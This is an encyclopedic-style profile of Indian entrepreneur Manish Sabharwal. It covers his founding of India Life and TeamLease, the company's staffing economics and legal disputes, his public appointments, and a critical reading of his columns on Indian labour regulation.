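# Manish Sabharwal: his career at India Life and TeamLease, his public posts and his columns on Indian work

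## Education, first job and India Life

Manish Sabharwal, born in Jammu and Kashmir in 1969, is an Indian entrepreneur who started two companies with Ashok Reddy. The first, India Life, ran payrolls and pension accounts for other employers. The later one, TeamLease Services, is a staffing company. It charges clients a fee to employ workers, pay them and handle their legal paperwork while they work at the client's site. TeamLease (2025) put its payroll at around 350,000 trainees and associates, its word for the workers it places with clients. Officials and editors listen to Sabharwal on jobs and wages partly because of the size of that payroll, and partly because he has sat on the board of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, and writes a column for The Indian Express.

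Sabharwal's parents were civil servants. He went to Mayo College, a boarding school in Ajmer, and then to Shri Ram College of Commerce in Delhi, where he and Reddy, both in the class of 1990, became friends. For the next four years he worked in Hyderabad as executive assistant to Nrupendra Rao, then chairman of the Pennar Group. He earned an MBA in 1996 from Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania.

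Sabharwal learned from Rao mainly that he could start a business with other people's money. As a civil servant's child, he had assumed that a person needed money of their own. In an interview with the Asia School of Business, *Want to Build a Company That Will Scale?*, he recalled watching Rao do business with other people's money and called it liberating. Rao had started a group, attracted investors and taken it through two share offerings, which made doing the same look possible. In Global Indian's profile, *Manish Sabharwal*, he credits those years, more than Wharton, with giving him the confidence to try it himself. He also draws on that job when he advises young people to take a big role in a small company, where they can see how the whole business works.

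Sabharwal developed the business plan for India Life while studying at Wharton. In 2003 he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal, that it had been his final project in six classes. He later told the Asia School of Business that it had been his project in 16 of his 21 courses. The idea came from a class on pension reform around the world taught by Olivia Mitchell, a professor of insurance who directed the school's Pension Research Council. He got first-year students to work on the plan as a field project, and he spent the summer between his two years at Wharton refining it in India.

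Sabharwal trained in commerce and business. He is not an economist, though he is easily mistaken for one because he has held a governing seat at the National Council of Applied Economic Research and his column is full of economic statistics. His accounts conflict on whether he studied public policy. In a talk published as Columbia Business School's *How to Build a Company and a Cause* (2018), he said he had left Wharton without taking a single course in it, but he told the Asia School of Business that the one he took was the funniest of his degree. He learned what he knows about Indian labour law chiefly by selling services to employers who had to obey it.

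### Hiring people legally in India

A job in India is formal when a recorded employer pays the worker with a payslip and makes the social security contributions that the law requires. Most Indian workers have no such job. They work for themselves, by the day, or for a small unregistered firm that keeps no record of them. TeamLease (2015), the draft prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, put self-employed and casual workers at about 82.1 per cent of the workforce, in a chapter based largely on survey data from 2011–12. Reddy said in Outlook Business' *Gurus of hiring* that barely 1.5 per cent of Indian labour was in the formal sector. He did not define the term, and his figure looks too low on any usual definition. The prospectus figure leaves about 18 per cent of workers in regular wage jobs. Many of those jobs came without social security, but excluding them seems unlikely to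 bring the share down to 1.5 per cent.

Two public institutions do the most to separate formal workers from other workers. The Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, or EPFO, runs a compulsory retirement fund. In the standard case, the employer deducts 12 per cent of the worker's basic pay, adds the same amount, and deposits both in the worker's retirement accounts. On basic pay of Rs 5,000 a month, the worker and the employer each contribute Rs 600. Employees' State Insurance, or ESI, is compulsory health insurance for workers below a wage ceiling, funded by a deduction from the worker's pay and a larger contribution from the employer. The provident fund generally applies to workplaces with 20 or more people, and ESI to those with ten or more.

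Either calculation is easy for one worker, but it is hard to do every month for thousands of workers in several states, as people join, leave and cross the ceilings. Until November 2025, when four labour codes replaced them, 29 central labour laws applied, and the states added their own rules. Besides making the monthly deposits, an employer had to provide for gratuity, a lump sum due to long-serving staff when they leave, and often for a company pension. *Why This ASP Flies* (Babu, 2001), a report on India Life in the magazine Business Today, described companies that kept staff just to deal with the regional provident fund commissioner and the Life Insurance Corporation, the state insurer. Accountants and personnel consultants would do the work for a fee, but they were local firms and not always reliable.

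Larger companies could also, with the authorities' permission, keep their provident fund money in a trust of their own instead of sending it to the EPFO. The government managed about 60 per cent of provident fund money at the end of 2001 and trusts managed the rest, according to Business Standard's *India Life Hewitt Seeks Guidelines For Pf Players*. A trust gave the company some control but a lot of extra work, since somebody had to invest the money within government limits and keep an account for every employee. It also put the company under a regulator that ran the rival fund. Reddy complained about this and asked the government to give the two jobs to separate bodies. His firm sold compliance, which may explain why he also wanted severe penalties for employers who broke the rules.

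### What India Life sold

Sabharwal first planned to start a life insurance company, but the government did not open that market in time. He then planned to manage pension money, but the reform he was counting on also stalled as governments fell in quick succession after his return in 1996. The finance chiefs he approached told him that their problem was pension administration, meaning record-keeping and deposits, and that anyone who wanted to manage the money would have to take on the paperwork. He and Reddy took on this work as what he called an interim detour, but it became their business, and payroll followed.

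Babu's report gives a fair picture of how the service worked by August 2001. After a client signed, India Life spent six to eight weeks collecting its employee data, agreeing what the service would cover and getting the records online. From then on the monthly routine was that of any Indian payroll:

1. The employer sends its salary list, with the month's joiners, leavers, absences and pay changes.
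2. The payroll firm works out each person's gross pay, then subtracts the worker's provident fund share, the ESI contribution if that person falls under the ceiling, and income tax.
3. What remains is net pay. The worker receives it with a payslip that shows every deduction.
4. The firm calculates the employer's own contributions, which come on top of the salary, and prepares the deposits: provident fund money for the EPFO or the company's trust, insurance money for ESI, tax for the tax department.
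5. It updates each worker's account, so that the balance matches what has gone in.

Employees could log in to India Life's website with a ten-digit number and a password to look up their provident fund balance, check whether they qualified for a loan against it, or see how much leave they had left. The company also ran a call centre, automated e-mail replies and a telephone system that took standard queries in six regional languages. Little of this was new in America, but workers in India had usually had to ask the personnel office for their provident fund balance and wait for an answer.

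The fee averaged Rs 60 per employee per month. Babu put the number of employees on India Life's clients' books at 185,000, which implies fees of a little over Rs 13 crore a year (a crore is 10 million), or roughly $2.8 million at the exchange rate of the time. The company had not yet broken even, and Reddy said that would take another eight months. It also looked after about Rs 900 crore of clients' pension money, on which Reddy claimed to earn 1.5 per cent more than the government's minimum of 9.5 per cent. Only Reddy's word supports that claim, and the margin is large given that the rules allowed only government securities.

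Sources disagree on when India Life was founded. Official biographies, such as the European Training Foundation's *Manish Sabharwal*, give 1996, the year he came home from Wharton. Babu gives 1998. Reddy has said the idea came up in Mumbai around 1995, when Sabharwal should still have been a student. Most likely, the two men began in 1996 and, a couple of years later, after the pension plan had failed, developed the service that clients went on to buy.

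Business Standard's *Inda Life Pension Gets $3 Million Funds* (2001) reported that View Group, a Boston private equity firm, put about $2.2 million into India Life's first round, with Centre Partners of New York as a second backer. Sabharwal remembers giving up half the company for $2 million and now thinks it was a bad deal.

### The sale to Hewitt

Hewitt Associates, an American consulting and outsourcing firm that later listed in New York, already had a small payroll business in India. Sabharwal says it had found 40 customers in three years, while India Life found 300 in four. Counts from the time put India Life's total lower, but still far above 40. It had 173 customers in May 2001 and 190 in August. The merged business had just over 250 in September, who together employed 2.4 lakh people. Clients included IBM, Pfizer, Cadbury and Whirlpool, and Sabharwal estimated that three-quarters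 were multinationals.

Hewitt bought India Life in two steps, in 2001 and 2003, though biographies, including TeamLease's own, date the sale to 2002. In September 2001 it bought 40 per cent, leaving the founders' side with 33 per cent and View Group with 27, according to Business Standard's *India Life Hewitt Plans To Acquire Accounting Firms*. Hewitt had wanted to buy the whole company then, but View Group would not agree. Hewitt bought the remaining 60 per cent in 2003, according to siliconindia's *Hewitt buys out local JV, shifts Asia-Pac business* (2003), and Sabharwal confirmed the purchase that year.

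Sabharwal had practical reasons to sell India Life to Hewitt. A company that hands over its payroll trusts a stranger with its staff's wages and its own legal record, and India Life was a little-known start-up. Hewitt's name made clients less wary, and its money paid for software that a small firm could not have kept up with. Looking back, he thinks he probably sold a few years too early, but says he was comparing the offer with zero.

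Hewitt cannot have paid $300 million for India Life, the figure given in the Asia School of Business interview, once in Sabharwal's own words and again in the note about him at the end. In its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to American regulators, for the year to September 2003, Hewitt Associates reported a combined cost of $14.6 million for controlling interests in its joint ventures in India, Singapore and the Netherlands, and an actuarial business in Ireland. Hewitt did not name India Life there, but India Life Hewitt was its Indian joint venture and the timing fits. The $14.6 million excludes the stake Hewitt bought in 2001, for which Business Standard reported an equity infusion of $5 million to $8 million. A year later, Hewitt carried all its minority holdings worldwide on its books at $6.7 million.

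By those numbers, Hewitt paid less than $23 million in cash for India Life, perhaps much less. The same accounts include several paragraphs on Hewitt's big acquisition, the British actuarial business of Bacon & Woodrow, which cost $259 million. A $300 million price for India Life would have been higher still, and about a hundred times the company's annual billing in 2001. No reliable source gives the actual price, and Outlook Business calls it undisclosed.

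Sabharwal stayed on after the sale and spent two years in Singapore as chief executive of Hewitt Outsourcing (Asia). India Life Hewitt had bought Embrace, a Singapore personnel services firm, in April 2003, and he reorganised it. Staff and software in India answered employees' questions, which were numerous and often anxious but mostly had standard answers. Relationship managers in Singapore handled employers' questions, which were fewer but harder. Payroll processing, claims and computing also moved to India. By then the combined business served about 400 companies and 350,000 employees across the region. Reddy later recalled having 450 to 500 clients within three years of the founding, which does not fit press reports of the period. Rediff's *Hewitt India to be Asia-Pacific hub* (2004) reported that the Indian unit alone had over 220 clients and 300,000 employee records in early 2004.

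The 2003 interview also records some of his early opinions. He was already complaining of "cholesterol", by which he meant the bureaucracy of a large company; he later used the word for Indian regulation. He said Asian companies were slow to outsource because they did not want to decide what to do with the clerks they already had. He did not solve that problem for them, since he preferred not to take over a client's staff. When the interviewer raised American fears about jobs moving to India, Sabharwal, who was then running an offshoring business, called much of this "unfair whining" and said that offshoring might be delayed but would not stop.

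Neither founder seems to have wanted a long career at Hewitt. Reddy told Outlook Business that they "still wanted to rule over our own kingdoms", and they founded TeamLease in 2002, before Hewitt had bought the last of India Life's shares.

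## TeamLease: how the business works and the posts he held

TeamLease started its staffing business in 2002. Sabharwal and Reddy had set up the company on 2 February 2000 as India Life Chakravarti Actuarial Services Private Limited, a name that suggests pension calculations, and renamed it in 2002. This is probably why TeamLease counted both 25 and 23 years of history in a December 2025 announcement, where it also described itself as a "staffing startup in 2002". A 2026 profile gives the starting date as 1999, which is before the company was set up.

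### One associate, from hiring to invoice

A company that needs forty assistants for its phone shops may use a staffing company such as TeamLease instead of hiring them directly. It may not know how long it will need them, or it may have shops in nine states and not want to learn nine sets of rules. TeamLease looks for candidates, or takes on people the client has already chosen, and signs an employment contract with each of them, usually for a fixed term. The shop manager sets the assistants' shifts and directs their work, but TeamLease is their legal employer, so it owes them their wages and has to answer to the labour inspector.

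Suppose one of them earns Rs 20,000 a month, of which Rs 12,000 is basic pay. At the end of the month the client confirms her attendance and TeamLease runs the payroll. If we ignore health insurance and income tax, TeamLease deducts Rs 1,440 for the provident fund and pays her Rs 18,560, with a payslip in its own name. It also owes the fund an employer's contribution of Rs 1,440. It then bills the client for the Rs 20,000 wage, the Rs 1,440 employer's contribution and a fee of, say, Rs 700, which comes to Rs 22,140 before sales tax. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic.

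The fee can be a fixed sum per head or vary with the associate's pay. In its results for the quarter to June 2026, TeamLease (2026) reported that more than 65 per cent of its new general staffing clients had signed on variable terms.

TeamLease must pay wages on a fixed day, so a client that pays its invoice late is in effect borrowing from the company. Most clients therefore pay before the wages go out. TeamLease put its "funding exposure", roughly the share of business in which it pays first and collects later, at 16 per cent, and its average wait for payment at six days. Clients also withhold income tax from their payments, which mostly cover workers' wages. The tax withheld can therefore far exceed what TeamLease owes, and by mid-2026 the company was waiting for about Rs 145 crore in refunds.

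### A large revenue and a small profit

TeamLease counts the whole Rs 22,140 as revenue because it has to pay the wage even if the client doesn't pay the invoice. India Life counted only its fees, which were a little over Rs 13 crore a year in 2001. TeamLease has less than twice as many people on its books as India Life's clients had then, but it reported revenue of Rs 11,790.67 crore for the year to March 2026, nearly all of which it passes on as wages and contributions.

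The accounts for the quarter to June 2026 show how little stays behind:

| | Rs crore | Per Rs 100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from operations | 3,034.69 | 100.0 |
| Pay and benefits, mostly associates' | 2,904.00 | 95.7 |
| Subcontractors | 66.01 | 2.2 |
| All other costs | 50.23 | 1.7 |
| Left from operations | 14.45 | 0.5 |
| Other income and joint venture | 21.81 | 0.7 |
| Tax | 1.81 | 0.1 |
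| Net profit | 34.45 | 1.1 |

The margin is about 1.1 per cent (34.45 divided by 3,034.69), compared with 1.2 per cent for the full year to March. Thin margins are normal in this trade. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Q2 Results* (2026), Quess, a larger rival, made Rs 75 crore on revenue of Rs 4,396 crore in the quarter to September 2026. That is a margin of 1.7 per cent.

TeamLease's margin is only 1 per cent, but the business needs little capital because clients fund most of the wages, and the year's profit came to about 13 per cent of shareholders' funds. In July 2026 the company completed a share buyback of up to Rs 238 crore, more than a year's profit, and still had Rs 350 crore of free cash.

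Other income, which normally means interest on deposits and tax refunds, is the more worrying line in the table. It supplied well over half of the pre-tax profit. It also accounted for nearly Rs 9 crore of the Rs 10 crore rise in pre-tax profit over the year, so staffing itself contributed little to the growth that Free Press Journal's *TeamLease Services Q1FY27 Profit Up 38% To ₹34.45 Crore, Revenue Rises 6%* put in its headline.

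TeamLease's tax is also low, at about 6 per cent of pre-tax profit for the year to March, compared with an ordinary company rate of around 25 per cent. This is probably due in large part to a deduction the government gives employers for net new hires, which TeamLease has claimed for its associates since 2016–17. The tax authorities accepted the claim for two years, then rejected it for 2018–19 and tried to reopen the earlier years. The Karnataka High Court first ruled for the company on one of those years, but in the June quarter it allowed the authorities' appeal. TeamLease has filed a new petition. If the petition fails, the company will also lose part of its past profit.

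TeamLease's profit per associate also varies by type of staffing. General staffing, which with the apprentices covers about 334,000 people, brought in Rs 2,796.50 crore and a profit of Rs 25.34 crore before finance costs and tax, or roughly Rs 250 per person per month. Specialised staffing, which places computer and telecom workers, had only 7,630 people but made Rs 11.09 crore, or about Rs 4,850 per person per month. Over two-thirds of its revenue comes from global capability centres, the offices that multinationals run in India for their own software and back-office work. Business Recorder also credited these centres with the 34.3 per cent rise in the division's revenue in the quarter to September 2025.

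The latest results are weaker. The German site FinanzNachrichten reported in *16,5 Prozent weniger Gewinn* (2026), on 5 November, that profit had fallen by 16.5 per cent and headcount by 8,200, while the specialised business grew. If the comparison is with the quarter to September 2025, for which Business Recorder reported a profit of Rs 27.52 crore, TeamLease made about Rs 23 crore. The headline overstated the problem by calling the company deep in crisis, with 8,200 jobs gone. Morningstar's *TeamLease Services Ltd* lists 2,466 employees, apparently the company's own staff, so nearly all of the 8,200 must have been associates or trainees. Some may have moved to a client's payroll.

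That had already happened on a larger scale. On an earnings call in February, TeamLease (2026) said it had lost about 27,000 people in the December quarter because of a regulatory problem at a client in the financial sector. In its July results, the company identified the client as a large non-bank lender that had taken about 23,000 associates onto its own payroll.

### From staffing to training and software

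TeamLease had a little over 30,000 associates in 2006. By June 2026 it had 341,330 people on its books, including 43,200 apprentices. In December 2025 the company said it had hired 24 lakh people (2.4 million) in 25 years and had 3.5 lakh (350,000) on its books, two figures that are often confused. About six in seven of the people it had hired had therefore left its payroll.

The company listed on the Bombay and National stock exchanges in February 2016, after selling Rs 190 crore of shares to 15 large investors, including Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch. Within the next two years, it moved into better-paid placements by buying two computer staffing firms, ASAP Infosystems for Rs 67 crore and Nichepro for Rs 29.5 crore, and then Evolve, which placed telecom workers. The company says its operating profit before depreciation has grown fourfold since the listing.

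TeamLease went into training because it kept meeting applicants whom no client would hire. In 2010 it bought IIJT, a chain of about 120 training centres. In 2013 it founded TeamLease Skills University in partnership with the government of Gujarat, and classes began the following year. TeamLease (2026) calls it India's first vocational university. TeamLease's apprenticeship programme places trainees with employers, who can try them out before hiring, while the trainees get a stipend and work experience. The number of trainees fell from 49,000 in June 2025 to 43,200 a year later. Part of that fall came from what TeamLease called planned exits, in which 5,500 trainees left in the June 2026 quarter, while it added about 2,100 others.

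TeamLease also acquired SchoolGuru, now TeamLease EdTech, which runs online courses for universities, and Avantis, now TeamLease RegTech, whose software tracks a company's compliance filings and deadlines. TeamLease raised its stake in Avantis to 61.5 per cent in 2021. Employers can buy the software even if they do not want associates, and it had 500 paying customers by June 2026, 300 of them added in two years.

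These other businesses bring in little money so far. The training, education technology and compliance software division lost Rs 4.43 crore on revenue of Rs 241.70 crore in the year to March 2026. Its results swing from quarter to quarter because the education business bills mostly between January and March. TeamLease also wrote off Rs 6.42 crore of its investment in a human resources software subsidiary, and in July 2026 it decided to leave Crystal HR, a joint venture it had entered under a January 2025 agreement. After a decade of diversifying, TeamLease still gets more than 90 per cent of its revenue from general staffing.

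TeamLease is also losing market share in staffing. Business Standard's *Flexi staffing employment rises 2.6% in Q1FY27, manufacturing leads* (2026) put India's formal flexi-staffing workforce, people employed through registered staffing companies, at 1.95 million in the June quarter, up 7.5 per cent in a year. TeamLease's staffing headcount, without apprentices, fell by about 1 per cent to roughly 298,000, or 15 per cent of that total. With the lender's 23,000 workers added back, the headcount would have grown by around 6 per cent, still a little slower than the market.

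### The dispute over contract work

Critics of contract staffing object that an associate can work beside a permanent employee, do much the same job, earn less and be let go first. The client can end the arrangement without dismissing anybody, because it never employed the associate. In India's registered factories, contract workers rose from about a fifth of the workforce early this century to about two-fifths in recent official surveys. They generally earn less than directly employed workers, though part of the gap comes from differences in the work. The rules under the 1970 contract labour law, which the labour codes have since replaced, entitled them to equal wages for the same or similar work, but an employer could avoid this by changing the job title.

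Most factory contract workers come through older and smaller labour contractors, so these figures are only indirect evidence about TeamLease. The company's results do not compare associates' pay with that of clients' permanent staff, but its totals allow a rough estimate of job security. The number of people it had ever placed rose from over 24 lakh in December 2025 to over 26 lakh in July 2026, while the number on its books stayed near 3.4 lakh. Allowing for rounding, the average stay is between nine months and a little over two years, well short of permanent employment. Some associates leave for better jobs, so a short stay is not always bad.

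TeamLease replies to critics that the usual alternative for its associates is informal work, with no payslip or provident fund, and that few are turning down a permanent post at a bank. In the June 2026 quarter, 30 per cent of the associates it hired were first-time job seekers, who seldom have much choice of employer. The argument is a good one for shop assistants and warehouse hands, given how many Indians work for themselves or by the day.

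The reply is much less convincing for the 23,000 people at the non-bank lender. The lender put them on its own payroll when regulation required it, so their alternative to staffing was direct employment at the same firm, which the lender could evidently manage. Whether their pay rose is unknown, and the lender might have hired fewer of them if it had always had to employ them itself. The reply is strongest where the client is small or the work is new, but TeamLease's clients include many large companies that would have run a formal payroll anyway.

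The reply also depends on TeamLease's workers getting the social security that informal workers lack. A case before the Gujarat High Court concerns trainees who did not get it. From 2014 to 2022 TeamLease Skills University placed trainees with clients under the National Employability Enhancement Mission, or NEEM, a central government training scheme. It paid each of them a stipend as a single sum and made no provident fund or ESI contributions. The EPFO's regional office in Vadodara considered the trainees employees and demanded Rs 395 crore, nearly three times the TeamLease group's profit for the year to March 2026. If the office is right, the employer should have contributed up to Rs 1,200 a month for a trainee on a stipend of Rs 10,000.

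The university has a serious defence. The scheme's rules state that no such contributions are due on the stipend, because the contract "assures training and does not constitute employment". But TeamLease quotes that clause from the rules as amended in June 2017, and the claim goes back to July 2014. The university also won an interim stay from the Madras High Court in a similar case. On 11 March 2026 the regional commissioner ruled that the law did cover the trainees, but did not fix an amount. The university challenged the order in May, and the court postponed the hearing twice, the second time to 22 September.

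TeamLease told the stock exchanges about the order only eight weeks later, when it filed the challenge. It explained the delay by saying that the order predated a June 2023 disclosure rule, and also that the order, which it dated to March 2026, had no amount attached. These explanations do not fit together well, though the first may refer to the original demand.

The clause doesn't settle the question as fully as TeamLease suggests, because the commissioner had to decide whether the provident fund law covered these people, even if the scheme's rules called them trainees. A trainee who spends the day doing a client's ordinary work looks a lot like an employee. Even if the university wins, these trainees went without a retirement contribution, which TeamLease says is one of the main differences between its jobs and informal ones.

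### His titles and the succession

Sabharwal was chairman when the company listed in 2016. By December 2025 he was executive vice chairman, and Narayan Ramachandran was chairman. Reddy, as managing director and chief executive, ran operations and dealt with the major clients. TeamLease credits Sabharwal with conceiving and building the company, and with championing labour reform and apprenticeships on advisory boards.

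On 4 December 2025 TeamLease told the exchanges that both founders would change roles, subject to shareholders' approval. Three changes took effect at the start of business on 2 February 2026:

- Sabharwal went from executive vice chairman to non-executive, non-independent director.
- Reddy went from managing director and chief executive to executive vice chairman, with a term that runs to 31 August 2030.
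- Suparna Mitra became managing director and chief executive for five years.

Mitra succeeded Reddy as chief executive, a post Sabharwal had not held. She came from Titan, where she had run the watches and wearables division, which had revenue of about Rs 4,500 crore in 2024–25. Reddy said the company would benefit from "leadership instincts that are fresh and different from ours". She signed the July 2026 results as chief executive, and Reddy signed them as executive vice chairman under his full name, Ashok Kumar Nedurumalli.

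As a non-executive director, Sabharwal sits on the board and votes but has no management job. He does not count as independent because he is a founder and still a shareholder. Press reports that call him chairman are years out of date, and those that date his change of role to 2025 mistakenly use the year it was announced.

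## Public appointments and columns on wages and regulation

Sabharwal gave up his management job at TeamLease in February 2026 but kept several seats on outside boards. His influence on them is hard to measure because such boards rarely publish who argued for what, so his columns are a better guide to his views.

### Boards and committees

Sabharwal's best-known outside post was a seat on the central board of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank. The government nominated him in February 2017 for a four-year term, along with the economists Rajiv Kumar and Ashok Gulati, according to the RBI's *Government of India nominates Dr. Rajiv Kumar, Dr. Ashok Gulati* (2017). The board provides the framework for the bank's work, and Mathrubhumi's *RBI Central Board explained* says its outside directors bring experience from fields such as industry and academia. A separate committee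 has set interest rates since 2016. Sabharwal's term was due to end in February 2021, and he is not among the directors listed in Business Today's *RBI appoints S Somanath, reappoints Anand Mahindra to its board* (2026).

In 2017 the Prime Minister's Office named Sabharwal one of five members of a task force on employment data, led by Arvind Panagariya of the government think tank NITI Aayog. The office complained that officials were making policy in "a data vacuum". The group reported that August and, according to The Hindu, wanted to replace the official five-yearly jobs survey with a regular labour force survey, updated every quarter in towns. Fieldwork on such a survey had already begun that April, so the group was not solely responsible for the change.

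The task force is more clearly responsible for the second result. The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Payroll Reporting in India* (2018) credits the task force with prompting the government to use administrative records to report on formal jobs. These counts are imperfect because a new provident fund account may mean a new job or an old one that the employer has only just registered.

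Sabharwal told Knowledge at Wharton that 27 per cent of Indians say they work for an employer with more than nine employees, while only 1.5 per cent of employers say they have that many. He thought this cast serious doubt on the survey data. But both figures can be right, because a small share of employers can employ a large share of workers. He counted 63 million enterprises and implied a labour force of about 500 million, so the larger employers would have about 140 workers each on average, which is plausible.

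Sabharwal still advises the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, who audits the central and state governments. He is a member of the office's twelfth Audit Advisory Board and also sat on the ninth. According to the office's *Audit Advisory Board*, the board suggests what to audit and how, and its unpaid members serve for two years from 16 July 2025. He is also vice-chairman of the National Council of Applied Economic Research (NCAER), an economics institute in Delhi, under Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, according to NCAER's *Governing Body*. He is managing trustee of the New India Foundation, which has paid writers since 2004 to produce books about India after independence.

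The foundation's biography also lists him as a member of the National Skill Mission, the central government's job training programme, and of the Central Advisory Board of Education, where central and state governments discuss education policy. It gives no dates. The biography TeamLease filed in December 2025 mentions neither, so he has probably left both. He has also sat on the board of Pennar Industries, part of the group where he had his first job, but the TeamLease filing omits this too. In late 2016 he was a consultant to the skill mission of Jammu and Kashmir and discussed its plans with the state's chief minister, according to Greater Kashmir's *JK Govt contemplates establishing skill development universities*.

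### The argument in his columns

Sabharwal was writing about labour law by February 2015, and may well have started earlier. That month a World Bank blog published his *Fixing India's labour law cholesterol*, which the World Economic Forum republished as *How should India reform labour laws?* He has since written for The Indian Express, Business Standard, Financial Express and Business Today. His co-authors include Janat Shah, then director of the Indian Institute of Management in Udaipur, Sandeep Agrawal of the compliance software firm Avantis, and Jayashri Patil of TeamLease.

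The core of the argument has hardly changed:

1. Most Indians who want work have some, but it pays too little to live on. He calls this employed poverty.
2. Pay depends mostly on where people work, because only a productive employer can afford high wages.
3. India has too few productive employers, because rules, filings and the threat of jail keep firms small and off the books. This is his "regulatory cholesterol".
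4. The government should therefore drop jail terms for minor offences, move its dealings with employers online and cut the number of rules.

His example for the second step, given in a podcast interview, is an electrician from Balasore, in Odisha, who can earn 25 times as much in Switzerland without learning a new skill (Zore, 2026, *How India Can Create 100 Million New Jobs In 7 Years!*). The comparison overstates the gap in purchasing power, because Swiss prices are very roughly five times India's. Sabharwal made a similar correction within India in a late 2016 column for The Indian Express, where he wrote that a young applicant treats Rs 4,000 a month in Gwalior as equal to Rs 18,000 in Mumbai.

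Even a fivefold gap in real pay for the same skill is large, and it supports his point that place matters. It is weaker evidence that the employer matters. An electrician in Zurich may wire a flat no faster than one in Balasore, but a Swiss electrical firm has to compete for workers with banks and drug companies. High pay in productive industries also raises pay in trades that are no more productive, so an Indian electrician's wages could rise a good deal without any change at his firm.

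Sabharwal also blames compulsory deductions. In 2015 he put them at 45 per cent of pay for someone earning Rs 5,500 a month and 5 per cent for someone earning Rs 55,000. He says low-paid workers prefer informal jobs because they compare the money in hand with the figure in the offer letter. His 45 per cent looks high, since workers' and employers' contributions to the EPFO and ESI then totalled about 30 per cent of pay, so he must have added other items. The worker also gets much of the provident fund money back with interest.

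His more serious complaint was that the funds gave poor value for money. By his figures, 55 million of the EPFO's 100 million accounts were dormant, and ESI paid out only 49 per cent of what it collected. He wanted workers to be free to skip their own 12 per cent contribution, move the employer's share to another pension scheme, and buy private health insurance instead of ESI. By 2026 he was calling both funds "national disasters". This criticism is awkward for TeamLease, which defends contract staffing partly by citing those two funds.

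For the third step he relies on a contrast between India's 63 million enterprises and its 28,000 companies with a paid-up capital of more than Rs 10 crore, the figure used in *To create 400 million jobs, India needs to reimagine the challenge* (Sabharwal and Patil, 2025). Paid-up capital, the face value of the shares a company has issued, is a poor measure of size. TeamLease has over 340,000 people on its books but a paid-up capital of less than Rs 20 crore. In 2016 Sabharwal had put the number of such companies at 18,000. The group that he says regulation is holding back had therefore grown by more than half in about eight years, though inflation helped raise some companies above the Rs 10 crore threshold.

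### From 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Sabharwal's complaint about regulation was mainly that it hurt competition. In *Incumbents vs insurgents*, he and Agrawal wrote that large factories deal with the rules through consultants, often former officials, while a founder struggling to raise money and find staff cannot. They asked the government to replace 44 central laws with one labour code, and more than 25 enterprise numbers with one.

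Sabharwal had a count of the rules by 2020, and by 2025 he was writing more about jail terms for employers. He and Patil counted more than 5,000 central provisions that could put an employer in prison, and more than 20,000 in the states. They proposed keeping jail for physical harm, deliberate fraud and damage to society too large for the offender to make good, and removing it for late or inaccurate filings. They thought this would eliminate almost half of the central provisions. They also proposed a national digital grid through which employers would file returns and get licences. The figure of 400 million jobs promised in the column's headline does not appear in its text.

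In 2026 Sabharwal told Zore that "four Ds" (deregulation, decriminalisation, digitisation and decentralisation) could unlock over 100 million jobs within seven years. Zore's written account gives no calculation for this estimate. The figure would be unremarkable as a count of all jobs, since official estimates show total employment rising by about 170 million between 2014–15 and 2023–24, much of it on farms and in self-employment. Because Sabharwal says India has no shortage of jobs, he presumably means well-paid formal ones. He had estimated that India had 100 to 125 million formal workers around the end of 2017, so he would be promising nearly as many again in seven years.

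Earlier, in late 2016, Sabharwal welcomed demonetisation, the government's sudden withdrawal of most banknotes, because it would destroy informal firms that paid less than the minimum wage. He wrote that, together with better infrastructure and lighter regulation, it could raise formal employment from 10 to 50 per cent of workers over the next decade, which has just ended. In official surveys for 2023–24, regular wage workers were still under a quarter of the workforce, and many of them had no social security.

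An Indian Express article on regulatory cholesterol, published on 15 May 2026, makes similar proposals but may not be his. Vision IAS's *Regulatory cholestrol is a silent tax clogging India's economy* (2026), a summary for exam candidates, does not say who wrote the article.

### Counting the rules

Sabharwal published his count in June 2020, according to Tandon, in *For each one, lose one*. It came from TeamLease's own compliance business. A compliance here is a single duty, such as keeping a register. The breakdown in ThePrint's *Ease of doing business?* shows what the total includes:

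| | Acts | Compliances | Filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 677 | 25,537 | 2,282 |
| All states together | 859 | 43,696 | 4,336 |
| Total | 1,536 | 69,233 | 6,618 |
| Maharashtra alone | 67 | 3,657 | 215 |

The total is a fair measure of how much law the governments have written, but no single employer faces all of it. A firm that operates only in Maharashtra, the most demanding state, could face at most 29,194 compliances, and it would face far fewer in practice because the central rules for a chemical plant do not apply to a school. An official told ThePrint that the analysis might be oversimplified and exaggerated for this reason.

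The number also depends on who is counting and when. In the same month the Observer Research Foundation (2020), a Delhi think tank working with Avantis, counted 1,074 laws and 58,726 compliances in six categories. In 2025 Sabharwal and Patil gave a figure of over 85,000, but it combined compliances, filings and jail provisions, so it cannot show whether the burden has grown. Open's *Dismantling the Regulation Raj* still repeated the count in round numbers and credited the phrase "regulatory cholesterol" to economists.

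### Wages or jobs

Sabharwal is right that few Indians can afford to be unemployed. Official surveys put unemployment at about 3 per cent in 2023–24, but they count unpaid helpers on a family farm as employed, and more than half of all workers are self-employed. The International Labour Organization calculates that average real earnings fell by about 1 per cent a year between 2012 and 2022 even for people with regular jobs, though those of casual workers rose from a much lower base.

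Youth unemployment is the main evidence against his 2016 claim that "anybody who wants a job has one". About 10 per cent of those aged 15 to 29 in the labour force were unemployed in 2023–24. In 2022 the rate was about 29 per cent among young graduates and about 3 per cent among young people who could not read or write.

Sabharwal would probably say that graduates are holding out for better pay while poorer people take what they can get. When 30 lakh people applied to be government peons, or office messengers, in Uttarakhand, he estimated that almost 85 per cent of them already had jobs. They wanted a secure post that he said paid more than twice the private wage. This is a reasonable explanation of much graduate unemployment, though the 85 per cent is his own estimate. But a graduate who waits two years for a decent post lacks a job as well as a good wage, so the shortage of jobs and the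 shortage of good wages overlap more than he allows.

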